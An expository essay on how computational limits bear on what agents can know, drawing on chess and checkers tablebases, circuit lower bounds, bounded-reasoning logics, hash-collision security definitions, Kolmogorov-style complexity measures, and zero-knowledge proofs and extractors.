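Researchers in Moscow completed the seven-piece Lomonosov tables in 2012. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later completed the first free set, called Syzygy. Rocky64 explains in *Eight-piece tablebases* that both sets cover every ending with up to seven pieces. In one of these endings, the quickest forced mate takes 549 moves. Anyone with an internet connection can look up that result in a second, though no human player could work it out.

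The tables for eight pieces are incomplete. Kryukov (2026), in the computer chess forum discussion *Tablebase suggestion*, counts 87,076,702,767,652 legal positions in the largest eight-piece ending, king, rook, bishop, knight and pawn against king, bishop and knight. That is a fifth of the number for all seven-piece endings together. In February 2026 the chess site Lichess released tables for many of the eight-piece positions that come up in practice. Lichess' *Op1* describes them as a collaboration with Marc Bourzutschky and gives their size as 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). They cover positions with one opposing pair of pawns, which block each other and so leave far fewer positions to store. In the same forum discussion, a user called syzygy (2026) says that computing them needs only 82.5 gigabytes of memory, in a post that Ajedrecista (2026) quotes. The same user later says that work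 on some nine-piece positions is under way.

A factor of about a hundred for each extra piece helps explain why eight pieces are taking so much longer than seven, but extending it to the whole game gives far too many positions. If each further piece multiplied the number of positions by 90, there would be about 10^63 positions with all 32 pieces on the board. The real total for chess is about 10^19 times smaller, partly because each piece leaves fewer squares for the others.

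Schaeffer's team built tables of all 39 trillion checkers positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached the tables. They began in 1989, stopped for several years, and in 2007 proved that perfect play leads to a draw. The forward search took about 10^14 calculations, although the game has five million times as many positions. A program can ignore most positions because, to prove that one side can get at least a draw, it only has to find one good move for that side at each turn and check it against every reply. The result therefore gives perfect play from the opening but not from every position.

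In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa reported in a preprint that Othello is also a draw. Othello has about 10^28 positions, some 20 million times as many as checkers. Neither method is close to solving chess from the opening position.

Checkers experts had long expected a draw. The calculation changed what they could look up, as the Texas run did for the record prime, but it didn't change how fast the computation needed to solve n × n checkers grows with n.

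### Setting a budget

These results suggest measuring how much computation the question itself takes and setting a limit on it. Such a limit applies to a 64-square board as easily as to any other. If it falls between the amounts needed for checkers and chess, perfect play counts as known in checkers but not in chess.

We then have to say who sets the budget. The following table compares three budgets with the computation that three tasks require. A typical chess position allows about thirty moves, so each further move by both players multiplies the number of lines of play by nearly a thousand. An exhaustive search for a mate in three therefore takes about 10^9 steps.

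| Task | Steps by known methods | A laptop for one minute (6 × 10^10 steps) | A million processors for ten years (3 × 10^23 steps) | The physical limit (10^122) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a mate in three | 10^9 | within budget | within budget | within budget |
| Solving checkers | 10^14 | too expensive | within budget | within budget |
| Solving chess | 10^60 | too expensive | too expensive | within budget |

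Aaronson cites an estimate from cosmology that no observable process can involve more than roughly 10^122 bits. If knowing a fact only required being able to compute it within that limit, everyone who knows the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. Being physically able to find something out is a much weaker condition than knowing it now.

A budget based on current technology gives the right answer for chess, but it implies that people knew the result of checkers while Schaeffer's computers were still working on it. It would also make what a person knows depend on machines she has never used. This kind of budget fits the question of what a society could find out if it wanted to.

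The most natural budget is the agent's own time. A player with two minutes on her clock can use only what she can work out in two minutes, while a correspondence player has days. Klassen and colleagues take a similar view of machines. Their logic describes what an agent would conclude with a given amount of effort, and they leave the agent to decide how much effort suits the situation. They mention Robert Kowalski's proposal for agents that repeatedly take in information, reason for a limited time and then act. Such an agent's budget is the time left before it has to act.

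This makes knowledge relative to a purpose. A player may know something in a correspondence game that she didn't know in an earlier two-minute game, even if she learned nothing in between, because she has more time to think. That seems acceptable. We already say that someone "knows" a phone number if she can recall it in a few seconds, but we would be less willing to say so if she needed it immediately to call an ambulance and couldn't think of it.

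### A bound for one fixed length

The table shows how much computation known methods need. To show that no method could need less, we need a lower bound, and most lower bounds in complexity theory describe only how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. In 1974 Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved one for questions of a fixed length, which they published in a journal in 2002 as *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*. The paper considers a formal language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. One true statement, put in English, is "For every finite set, there is a number larger than all its members". Logicians call the theory WS1S and already had an algorithm that decides whether any sentence in the language is true.

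Stockmeyer and Meyer measured the difficulty of a finite set of questions by how many logic gates a circuit needs to answer them. A logic gate takes two bits and outputs one, and a circuit is a network of gates. They couldn't use time as the measure, because a machine with all the answers hard-wired can reply as soon as it has read the question. They proved that any circuit that correctly decides every sentence of up to 610 symbols has more than 10^125 gates. Even if each gate were as small as a proton, the circuit wouldn't fit in the known universe.

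The proof begins with a counting argument. There are 2^(2^429) ways to assign "yes" or "no" to each string of 429 bits, which is more than the number of circuits with 2^419 gates of a certain simple type. So there is an assignment that no circuit of this size can compute.

The language can describe circuits. For any string x of 429 bits, it has a sentence of 610 symbols that means, in effect, "The alphabetically first assignment that no circuit of 2^419 gates computes gives 'yes' for x". Suppose a circuit could decide all sentences of this length. Adding a small circuit that turns x into the sentence about x would give a circuit that computes the assignment. No circuit of 2^419 gates can do that, so after allowing for the added part and the different types of gate, the circuit that decides the sentences needs more than 2^416 gates, which is about 1.7 × 10^125.

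This result answers the objection that complexity theory has no consequences for questions of ordinary size. No agent could contain a circuit that answers all these questions, even though each one fits on half a page. Stockmeyer and Meyer extended the result to circuits that use random bits and are right with a probability of at least two thirds, though the questions are then slightly longer, at 614 symbols.

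However, the bound is for the whole set of sentences. For any single sentence, either a circuit that always answers yes or one that always answers no will be right. The bound also doesn't show that most of the sentences are hard. Stockmeyer and Meyer point out that a circuit that makes a few mistakes can be repaired by adding a table of corrections. So a circuit with fewer than 10^124 gates must be wrong about more than 10^121 sentences, but this is a tiny fraction of all the sentences of that length, and a much smaller circuit might be right about nearly all of them.

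Nobody has a comparable bound for chess. The proof for WS1S works because its sentences can describe circuits, and there is no obvious way to describe circuits with positions on a 64-square board. Without a bound, we can't exclude a simple rule for perfect play. Nim, in which players take counters from several piles, has such a rule. Charles Bouton found in 1901 that, however many positions the game has, a player can decide whether a position is won by writing the sizes of the piles in binary and checking whether each column contains an even number of ones.

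A particular person doesn't know the result of chess because her own procedure for finding it would exceed her computing budget. This is true even if a better procedure exists that she has never heard of. We need a lower bound only for the stronger claim that nobody could ever know.

### One more easy step

There is an argument against setting any limit on how much computation knowledge can require. Suppose that Ann can always recognise checkmate, and that she knows whatever follows by one easy inference from what she already knows. If she knows the result of every position she can reach in one move, she knows the result of the current position, because she only has to compare them. So she knows every mate in one, therefore every position in which all her moves allow a mate in one, and therefore every mate in two. A program builds a tablebase in the same way. If White can force a win from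 the opening position, repeating these steps enough times leads to the conclusion that Ann knows that too.

Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper use the general form of this argument against models that describe an agent's beliefs at a single moment. If the agent believes everything that follows from her beliefs in one step, she also believes what follows in two steps, and so on, until she is logically omniscient. Hawke and colleagues note that Bjerring and Skipper follow Johan van Benthem in treating omniscience as a problem about how beliefs change. In Bjerring and Skipper's model, a competent reasoner can come to believe the easy consequences of her beliefs by reasoning for a certain number of steps, but she needn't believe them already.

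Ho Ngoc Duc had proposed something similar in the 1990s. His logic describes what an agent can know after some train of thought, and in later work he added limits on how long it takes. In a logic with step counts, the rule for drawing a conclusion takes this form:

> If an agent can know p within n steps and "if p then q" within m steps, she can know q within n + m + 1 steps.

The 1 counts the inference itself. Suppose Ann has stored the statement A0 and a thousand conditionals, "if A0 then A1", "if A1 then A2" and so on, and can recall them all in no steps. By the rule, she can know A1 within one step, A2 within two, and A1000 within a thousand. With a budget of 100 steps, the rule takes her only up to A100, so we can accept every instance of it without concluding that she knows A1000.

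The count rises faster when she has to work out both premises. If each takes n steps, the conclusion takes 2n + 1, so twenty layers of such inferences take 1,048,575 steps (2^20 − 1) unless she can reuse some of her results.

The rule assumes that reasoning only ever adds to what someone knows, which Hawke and colleagues deny. In their example, Beth knows one theorem because her reliable tutor told her, and mistakenly believes another because her usually reliable professor told her. She then works out that the two contradict each other and reasonably stops believing either, so she loses knowledge by reasoning correctly. A long calculation in someone's head may also fail to give them knowledge, even if they have plenty of time, because they could make a mistake along the way. If Ann has a one per cent chance of a slip at each step, her chance of completing 70 steps without one is only about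 a half.

Klassen and colleagues instead measure effort by how an agent splits a problem into cases. The agent uses one unit of effort to suppose first that a statement is true and then that it is false, and another unit to do this again inside either case. In Schwarz's example of a missed checkmate, he makes a move without noticing that it lets his opponent mate him in two. His opponent can move a bishop, which leaves Schwarz only two replies, A and B, and both allow mate. An agent that has stored "I will play A or B", "if A, I am mated" and "if B, I am mated" can't conclude with no units of effort (level 0) that it will be mated. With one unit (level 1), it can suppose that it plays A, then that it doesn't, and find that it is mated in both cases.

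A chain of conditionals like A0 to A1000, however, takes no effort in this system, no matter how long it is. Chess players likewise find a long series of forced moves easier to follow than a short one with many branches. But the system still has the problem of small steps. Suppose the agent has stored every rule used to build a tablebase, written out separately for each position, such as "if White wins after each of these three replies, then White wins here". These rules form chains that need no division into cases, so if White can force a win from the opening, the agent knows it at level 0. The agent would have to store more than 10^44 sentences, but the levels don't measure how much memory it uses.

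Schwarz's example also fits poorly with the n + m + 1 rule. The proof that his move allows mate takes only a few steps, so by the rule he could have known it within a few steps, but he overlooked it. The rule counts the steps in a proof that someone has already found. To find the proof by trying everything, he would have had to examine his opponent's moves, his replies, the mating moves and the possible escapes, or about 30^4 = 810,000 lines of play. The budget therefore has to cover the search as well as the proof. This also explains why Schwarz feels he knew everything in the explanation all along. Once someone points out the bishop move, the search is over, and he could have managed each remaining step alone.

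Parikh studied a similar problem about numbers in *Existence and Feasibility in Arithmetic* (1971). He added a new word, "feasible", to ordinary arithmetic and assumed that 0 is feasible, that x + 1 is feasible whenever x is, that sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible, and that a certain enormous number isn't. These assumptions contradict each other. But Parikh proved that if the number is large enough, any proof of the contradiction is too long for anyone to write out, and that short proofs from these assumptions never lead to a false statement of ordinary arithmetic. People can therefore reason safely with a word that has no sharp boundary, as long as their proofs are short.

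We have to reject the principle that one more easy step always preserves knowledge. We can't treat knowledge in the same way, accepting the principle and relying on the fact that nobody can take 10^60 steps, because the argument needs far fewer lines than that. If one step always preserves knowledge, so do two steps, and therefore four, and therefore eight. After 200 doublings we reach 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60 steps, and the whole argument fits on a few pages. Parikh's theorem doesn't help here, because it requires the infeasible number to be vastly larger than 10^60. If we count steps, each doubling also doubles the number in the conclusion, so we get only the harmless claim that Ann could know the result of chess within 1.6 × 10^60 steps.

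A cut-off of exactly 100 steps is hard to defend as an account of the word "knows", since one more step makes no important difference. If we instead say "Ann can tell within a minute", the limit is part of the claim and needs no defence. "Knows" can stay vague, like "tall", because its exact boundary rarely matters. Whether Ann knows that there is a mate in three may depend on how long we give her. But she would not know the result of perfect play even if we allowed her a billion billion times the computation a laptop can do in a minute.

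## Hash collisions that exist but that nobody has found

Three very short programs print "White wins", "Black wins" and "draw", and one of them immediately gives the right result for chess. Ann doesn't know the result, because she can't tell which program is right. The same problem affects how cryptographers define security for hash functions.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a US government standard that Bitcoin also uses, produces hashes of 256 bits. People who download a file can check it by comparing its hash with a published one, and digital signature software usually signs the hash instead of the whole file. Both uses become unsafe if a forger can prepare a collision, a pair of different files with the same hash.

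SHA-256 must have collisions. There are 2^257 − 1 strings of at most 256 bits, counting the empty one, but only 2^256 possible hashes, so at least two of these strings share a hash. Nobody has found such a pair, but a program that prints one exists. It consists of two "print" instructions with the pair written into them, is under a hundred bytes long, and finishes in a millionth of a second.

Every question with a short answer has a fast program that just prints the answer, so knowing the answer can't simply mean that a fast program for it exists. Limiting the number of steps doesn't help by itself, because this program fits within almost any limit. Requiring evidence doesn't help either. It would rule out a program that just prints "yes" when asked whether R8177207 is prime, since that output gives us no reason to believe it. But a program that prints a collision would meet the requirement,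 because anyone can check the collision by computing two hashes, and that program exists even if nobody has found it.

### SHA-1 before and after 2017

SHA-1, an older standard, produces hashes of 160 bits. Someone who hashes 2^80 different files can expect to find a collision, because those files form about 2^159 pairs and each pair has one chance in 2^160 of matching. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method that they estimated would need only 2^69 hash computations, but they didn't produce a collision. In February 2017 researchers at Google and at CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. They used about 2^63 (9 × 10^18) hash computations.

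The program that prints those two files was just as short and fast in 2016, so its existence can't explain what changed, which is that people now had the files. The files also let anyone make as many new collisions as they like by adding the same text to the end of both, whereas the factors of RSA-260 help with no other RSA number. This works because SHA-1 reads a file in blocks and keeps only a short intermediate result, which becomes the same for both files early on.

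SHA-256 has resisted attack much better. It mixes each block of input in 64 rounds, and researchers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer rounds. *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, 2025) reports that they had found actual collisions for 27 rounds by 2011, 28 by 2013 and 31 by 2024. An earlier method for 31 rounds needed about 2^48 units of memory, and *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a way to avoid this. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the record to 35 rounds and also describes attacks on 36 and 37 rounds that are impractical to carry out. Its method failed at 38. None of this proves that collisions in the full function are hard to find.

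### Stating theorems about what people have

Under the usual definition, a system is secure if no efficient program breaks it. No single hash function meets this definition for collisions. *A footnote on collision-resistance* makes this point about SHA-512, a relative of SHA-256 with a longer output, and jokingly suggests that an honest definition would have to mention the circumstances of the researchers looking for collisions, such as Wang's laboratory.

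Theorists normally avoid the problem by defining security for a large family of hash functions. Someone picks one at random, using a public string called a key, and the attacker has to find a collision in that function. A short program can't have a collision for every key hard-wired into it. But the hash functions people use have no keys, as Rogaway (2006) observes in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*. SHA-1's starting constant could be called its key, but NIST, the US standards agency, never claimed to have chosen it at random, and it doesn't look random to Rogaway. He also thinks a definition should keep to the cryptanalyst's simple goal of publishing a collision for the one function NIST specified.

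Rogaway holds that a hash function is collision resistant because of "humanity's inability to find a collision", which no mathematical definition can state directly. A traditional theorem has the form "if an efficient attack on some protocol exists, then an efficient program for finding collisions exists". For a single hash function, such a program exists whether or not the attack does, so the theorem is useless. Rogaway's version instead gives an explicit construction for turning any attack on the protocol into a collision, so anyone who has an attack can also find a collision.

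Take signatures. Suppose Alice signs a document by computing its hash and applying a signature scheme that works only on 256-bit strings. An attacker may ask her to sign some documents of his choice, and then has to produce a valid signature on a document she hasn't signed. If he succeeds, there are two possibilities:

- His document has the same hash as one that Alice signed. The two documents are then a collision.
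- Its hash is new. He has then forged a signature on a 256-bit string that Alice never signed, which breaks the underlying scheme.

Rogaway writes out one program for each case. Both run the attacker and answer his requests. The program that looks for a collision also compares the hash of his final document with the hashes of the documents he asked Alice to sign. The two programs' chances of success add up to at least the attacker's, so if he forges a signature 30 per cent of the time, at least one of the programs succeeds at least 15 per cent of the time. Both programs take little longer to run than the attacker does. So if nobody can find collisions and nobody can break the underlying scheme, nobody can forge Alice's signature.

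These programs only need to run the attack, so someone who doesn't understand the attack can also use them. Rogaway mentions a sealed device, or a brain that happens to do some task well. Aaronson's requirement that an agent know what her algorithm computes would be too strong here, because a forger who owns such a device is a threat even if he can't explain how it works.

Theorems of this kind are useful before anyone has settled the mathematics. Rogaway gives the example of a signature scheme with a construction that turns any forgery into a way to factor huge numbers. If people take a hundred years to learn to factor such numbers, the scheme is safe for those hundred years, even if a fast method existed all along.

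Like Pucella's laws for an agent with given rules, the theorems establish what someone has if she already has something else, but they don't define having it. Rogaway doesn't define a collision-resistant function without a key, except for functions whose output can be made longer without limit, and he gives no advice on how to recognise a good one.

### When is a program "explicitly given"?

Rogaway states in his theorems that the programs are "explicitly given in the proof". Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, object that he never defines this phrase, and show that the proof can reintroduce hard-wired answers.

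If "explicitly given" means that the program's text appears somewhere in the proof, someone could write a proof with one case for each pair of inputs. In the first case, 0 and 1 collide and the program is "print 0; print 1". In the next, 0 and 2 collide and the program prints those, and so on through all pairs of 257-bit strings. One of the cases must apply, so the proof is correct. It "gives" a program that finds a collision without using any attack on the protocol, so the same proof would work equally well for a protocol that anyone could break.

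That proof is far too long to write, but limiting the length of proofs doesn't solve the problem. Consider all the short candidate proofs that consist of a single pair, the claim that it collides, and the program that prints it. Almost all of them are wrong, but at least one is correct, so the theorem has a short proof that nobody has found.

The objection disappears if the theorem has to contain the program, since anyone who reads the theorem then has the program. Bernstein and Lange accept that this works but find it too rigid. Some standard security proofs build a series of programs whose number depends on the attack, and no fixed text could contain them all. Researchers who combine two theorems would also have to copy the programs from both.

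Rogaway describes his two programs in a few paragraphs, so nobody would mistake them for a trick. The objection is that his rule relies on readers to see this. That is probably good enough for a working cryptographer, but a definition of knowledge that relied on readers' judgment would leave "having a program" unexplained.

### Attacks that are fast to run and slow to build

Hard-wired answers can also make ordinary codes look weak. AES-128 is a widely used cipher with a 128-bit key, and trying every key takes about 2^128 steps. In 1980 Martin Hellman described a way to save time with a table prepared in advance:

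1. Choose a fixed block of text and encrypt it with some key. Use the 128-bit result as the next key, encrypt the same block with that, and continue for 2^43 steps.
2. Do this from 2^43 different starting keys, and store only the start and end of each chain.
3. To find an unknown key, take the same block encrypted with it and continue the chain from there. If the unknown key is on one of the chains, this soon leads to a stored end.
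4. Go back to the start of that chain and run it forward until the unknown key appears.

One table covers about 2^86 keys. With 2^43 tables, each using a slightly different rule for getting the next key, an attacker has a good chance of finding any key in about 2^86 steps. Building the tables takes about 2^128 steps, so he gains nothing if he builds them for a single key.

The standard definition of security measures an attack by its running time plus the length of its program. Cryptographers included the length to exclude programs that contain a complete list of keys. But the tables used in the attack on AES-128 have only about 2^86 entries, so the sum is still far less than 2^128. Bernstein and Lange conclude that the usual claim about AES-128, that no attack has a sum much below 2^128, is false as stated. They find the same problem with the elliptic curve P-256, where an attack takes about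 2^86 steps to run but 2^170 to prepare. They stress that users have nothing to worry about, because the fault is in the definition.

Their paper compares several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on the AES-128 tables | Their view |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the definition and accept the lower security figures | The attack still costs about 2^86 | Against |
| Count the logic gates in a circuit | It still costs about 2^86 | Against |
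| Multiply the area of a chip by its running time | It costs about 2^128, like trying every key | For |
| Require a small program that can print the attack at reasonable cost | It no longer counts, because printing the tables takes about 2^128 steps | For |
| Define security only for families of ciphers | It no longer counts, but AES-128 itself no longer has a security level | Against |

They argue against keeping the definition by asking why anyone should fear an attack that takes 2^60 steps to run but 2^300 to find more than one that takes 2^70 steps to run and no effort to find. Ignoring the steps needed to find an attack, even as a precaution, can also do harm, because it can lead users with limited computing power to strengthen the wrong part of a system and weaken another.

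Counting chip area works because memory takes up space. A chip that holds one table needs an area proportional to 2^43 and runs for about 2^43 steps, so its area times its running time is 2^86 for covering 2^86 keys. A chip of the same size that just tried keys would cover as many in the same time.

This does not rule out a hard-wired collision, which needs hardly any area. Bernstein and Lange's other recommendation is meant to do that, by limiting both the size of a first program that prints the attack and the resources that program uses. The first program could itself contain the collision, so the size limit has to be smaller than the collision. They note that the shortest hard-wired pair takes roughly as many bits as one hash. For SHA-256 that is about 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and a limit that low would exclude nearly every useful program. They think the definition makes sense for hashes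 longer than about a megabyte, and say that a definition for SHA-512 remains an open problem.

Real attackers have gigabytes of software. Bernstein and Lange reply that people and their software are the product of simple physical laws acting for a long time. A short program could simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves and attacks the code. If so, a limit on program size excludes nothing that people could discover, as long as the limit on computation allows the simulation. The simulation would take far more computation than any real attacker could perform, so the argument is of little use in deciding what a particular person has.

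### Charging for length and time

Levin, whose search runs all programs side by side, also devised a measure that puts a program's length and running time into one number, called Kt:

Kt(x) is the smallest value of |p| + log2(t) over all programs p that print x, where |p| is the length of p in bits and t is the number of steps p takes.

Adding one bit to a program raises Kt by as much as doubling its running time. Levin's search uses the same trade-off, giving a program half as much of the time for each extra bit of length. If a program of length |p| prints the answer in t steps, the search finds the answer after about 2^|p| × t steps. Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time needed to find the answer by trying programs blindly.

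Any colliding pair will do, so we use the one that is easiest to produce. The table gives rough values for SHA-256, assuming that its hashes behave like random strings and that nobody has a better attack. We measure time in hash computations, count printing as one computation, and leave out the fixed parts of each program.

| Program | Hard-wired bits | Hash computations | Length + log2(time), as in Kt | Length + time |
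|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 0 | 2^128 | 128 | 2^128 |
| Search from a lucky starting point | 128 | 2^64 | 192 | about 2^64 |
| Printing a pair | 256 | 1 | 256 | 257 |

The program in the middle row searches 2^64 hashes for a collision. From a random starting point, its chance of success is only about one in 2^129. But there are about 2^129 starting points to choose from, so we can expect at least one to work, and the program has a working one written into it.

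A SHA-256 collision has a Kt score of about 128 plus a constant, and hard-wiring the answer gives a higher score. We wanted this result because the best generic way to get a colliding pair is still to search for it. Kt also gives the right result for the AES-128 tables. Writing them out in full would give a score above 2^86, while the short program that builds them scores about 128, the same as trying every key.

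The measure also helps with Aaronson's worry that a model based on Cobham's axioms treats every fast algorithm as available to people, including those nobody has discovered. If there is a fast factoring method whose shortest program is a thousand bytes long, using it adds at least 8,000 to the measure. We can't say that someone knows the factors of a large number just because such a program exists.

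### Instance complexity

Kt is less useful for yes-or-no questions, because one of the two possible answers is always right and each takes one bit to print. Pekka Orponen, Ker-I Ko, Uwe Schöning and Osamu Watanabe designed a measure for these questions, called instance complexity. Suppose we want to know whether x belongs to a set A, such as the composite numbers, and allow a program t(n) steps on an input of n bits. The instance complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that meets these conditions:

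- For every input, it answers "yes", "no" or "?" within the time allowed.
- Its "yes" and "no" answers are always correct.
- For x itself, it answers "yes" or "no".

The program that always answers "yes" fails, since it is wrong about 7,919. For a hundred-digit number ending in 0, a very short program works: "If the last digit is 0, answer 'yes'; otherwise answer '?'." A program hard-wired to answer "yes" for that one number and "?" for everything else also meets the conditions, but it needs about 330 bits to recognise the number, unless the number has a shorter description. Unlike with 432,150, we therefore don't have to choose a family for the number, because the shortest program determines one.

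A single polynomial-time program decides every question in a family exactly when, for some polynomial time limit, the questions' instance complexities are all at most some fixed number. If such a program exists, its own length is such a number. Conversely, suppose every question has a suitable program of at most c bits. There are only finitely many programs that short, so we can run all those that never answer wrongly and take the first "yes" or "no". Orponen and colleagues conjectured that in any family without such a bound, infinitely many questions need a program not much shorter than one with the question hard-wired into it.

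### The machine, the exchange rate and the threshold

For 432,150 itself, the short rule has almost no advantage. The number takes only 19 bits to write in binary, and whether a program that tests the last digit can be shorter than that depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this dependence because changing the language changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount. That amount stops mattering as numbers get longer, but it can decide the result for a single question.

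For SHA-256, the machine determines whether the ordinary search or the program with a hard-wired colliding pair has the lower value. The search's value of 128 assumes a machine with SHA-256 built in. On a machine without it, the search program has to contain instructions for computing the hash, which take at least a few hundred bytes in ordinary machine code, or a few thousand bits. The hard-wired program doesn't need these instructions, so its value is still not much more than 256, which is lower than the search's.

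The last column of the table shows how much depends on the exchange rate. If we add the time itself instead of its logarithm, the total is 257 for printing a pair and 2^128 for searching for one. Levin's rate makes sense for someone who tries programs at random, but people don't write programs that way. A programmer can write a thousand correct bytes in an afternoon, and at Levin's rate each of those 8,000 bits would count as much as doubling the running time. *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models* avoids choosing a rate by counting the bits of stored advice separately from the work of the attack. Having two numbers is more informative for a cryptographer, but a definition of knowledge needs a yes or a no.

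We also need a threshold. A laptop can do about 2^36 steps in a minute, but a threshold of 36 would rule out any program longer than 36 bits, including almost everything already on the laptop. We can correct this by counting only what the agent has to add to her stored truths and programs, which theorists call conditional complexity. Once the researchers at Google and CWI had written their attack program, a SHA-1 collision had a conditional complexity of about 63 for them, plus a few bits for starting the program. After the program had finished, the complexity was almost zero, because they could print the two files from memory. They would therefore have known a collision before they ran the program if the threshold were 70, but not if it were 36.

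## Proving that one knows a secret without revealing it

Cryptographers often ask only whether a conversation gave someone anything she couldn't have worked out without it, so they don't need a threshold for what she knows. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) defined a message as conveying knowledge if it contains the result of a computation that the recipient couldn't feasibly do herself.

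Knowledge in this sense differs from information. If Alice sends Bob a thousand random bits, he receives a thousand bits of information but no knowledge, because he could have tossed a coin a thousand times himself. If she had sent him the factors of RSA-260 before anyone published them, he would have gained a lot of knowledge but no information in the technical sense, since the number determines its factors. In Hintikka's model, Bob would learn from the random bits but not from the factors, because people learn only about things they haven't observed, such as how someone else's coin landed. Goldwasser and colleagues compare their subject to physics, where people with limited resources study something that is open to everyone.

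They illustrate the idea with a reporter who is deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can produce conversations on his own with the same probabilities as the real ones, the call is pointless. If he has one chance in four of producing an honest conversation, the officer may tell him something new, but at most two bits of knowledge. If his chance is one in 2^100, the officer could tell him much more, and he should call.

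### Simulators

The formal definition replaces the typewriter with a program called a simulator. A prover and a verifier exchange messages about a public statement x, and the prover tries to convince the verifier that x is true. The verifier has to work in polynomial time and may use random bits. Her "view" consists of those random bits and all the messages. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, also give her an extra input H, which stands for anything relevant she already has. Their definition then comes to this:

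A protocol is zero-knowledge for a set L of true statements if, for every polynomial-time verifier V, there is a randomised program M that runs in polynomial time on average and whose output M(x, H) is indistinguishable from V's view for every x in L and every additional input H.

Real and simulated views are "indistinguishable" if every family of polynomial-size circuits that output 0 or 1 is almost equally likely to output 1 on either kind of view. More exactly, for any such family and any constant e, the two probabilities must differ by less than 1/|x|^e for all long enough x in L, where |x| is the length of x. If the two distributions of views are identical, the protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge.

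Informally, the verifier could have produced everything she saw without the prover, so she learns only that x is true. The definition covers every verifier V, including one who breaks the rules to trick the prover into revealing more.

The extra input H represents stored truths. It can include what the verifier remembers from earlier conversations, so a protocol fails the test if it leaks something useful only in combination with those memories. Goldwasser and colleagues report that without H they couldn't prove that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge when repeated.

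What the verifier learns also depends on her private random bits. Suppose she squares a random number and sends its remainder on division by 1591, and a prover who has the factors of 1591 replies with a random square root of that remainder. Anyone could fake these two messages by choosing the reply first and squaring it. But the verifier also has her original number, which she can compare with the reply. If she squared 270, she sent 1305, and if the reply is 418, then 418 − 270 = 148 shares the factor 37 with 1591. She has a one in two chance of finding a factor this way.

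The main example in the 1985 paper concerns squares. A number y is a square modulo N if some square leaves the same remainder as y on division by N. In general, nobody knows a fast way to decide this for a large N without its prime factors. For N = 15, the squares of numbers that have no common factor with 15 leave only the remainders 1 and 4, so 2 isn't a square modulo 15. A prover who can recognise squares could convince a verifier of this as follows:

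1. The verifier picks a random number r that has no common factor with 15 and tosses a coin. For heads she sends the remainder of r^2, and for tails the remainder of 2r^2. With r = 7, these are 4 and 8.
2. The prover says how the coin landed. Since 4 is a square and 8 isn't, he is always right.

If 2 were a square, then 2r^2 would also be a square, and the prover could only guess. He would pass all twenty rounds about once in a million attempts.

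An honest verifier gains nothing from the answers, because she already knows how the coin landed. But with a large N, a dishonest verifier could send the number 42 instead and find out whether 42 is a square. The published protocol prevents this by making the verifier first show that she already knows the answer to her question. To prove that the protocol works, Goldwasser and colleagues had to consider what it means for a machine to know something.

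### Extractors

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested a definition of what a machine knows in what they called a parenthetical section. Suppose a machine picks two large primes at random, multiplies them, erases them and prints only the product. Under the definition, the machine knows the two primes if an efficient procedure that monitors it can use it to compute them. The procedure may run the machine several times and change what is on its tapes between runs. Cryptographers now call such a procedure an extractor.

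Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, turned this into a formal definition. They wanted people to be able to identify themselves by showing that they have a secret, without handing over a password that somebody could copy. The verifier usually knows already that the secret exists. For instance, every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, so the verifier learns something new only from a proof that someone has the factorisation. Their motivating example, which they admit is technically inaccurate, is a mathematician who convinces a sceptic that he has settled Fermat's last theorem (then still open) without revealing whether he has a proof or a counterexample.

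In their definition, a protocol is a proof of knowledge if an efficient extractor recovers the secret from any prover who convinces the verifier with probability above 1/n^a on inputs of n bits. The constant a is chosen beforehand, and the extractor may depend on it.

Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, objected that this requires too little. A prover might succeed with probability 1/n at infinitely many lengths, 1/n^2 at infinitely many others, 1/n^3 at others again, and so on. No single choice of a covers all these lengths, and the successes are too frequent to ignore. Their own definition has a single extractor whose running time depends on how often the prover succeeds:

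> Suppose a prover convinces the verifier on input x with probability p(x) > κ(x). Then the extractor, given x and the ability to run the prover, finds a secret that fits x in at most |x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x)) steps on average.

Here c is a constant, and the "knowledge error" κ(x) is the probability with which someone who doesn't have the secret may still convince the verifier by a lucky guess. Some prover must also be able to convince the verifier every time, which rules out a verifier who never accepts.

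The division by p(x) has a practical reason. Suppose Alice will send Bob the solution to a puzzle only if he convinces her that he already has it. This should give him no new knowledge. To prove that, we need a simulator that plays Alice's part without having the solution, so it must extract the solution from Bob whenever his proof succeeds. If κ is zero and Bob succeeds with probability p(x), the simulator has to extract the solution in a fraction p(x) of the runs, taking at most |x|^c / p(x) steps each time. Extraction therefore takes at most |x|^c steps per run on average, however small p(x) is.

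The two papers also disagree about whether to allow machines with unlimited computing power. Feige and colleagues exclude them because such a machine by definition knows everything about its inputs, which is logical omniscience again. Bellare and Goldreich allow them because their definition covers only the knowledge that a prover demonstrates. An unlimited machine can demonstrate that it has the secret by answering every challenge, but if it only prints "hello", it demonstrates nothing, whatever it could have computed.

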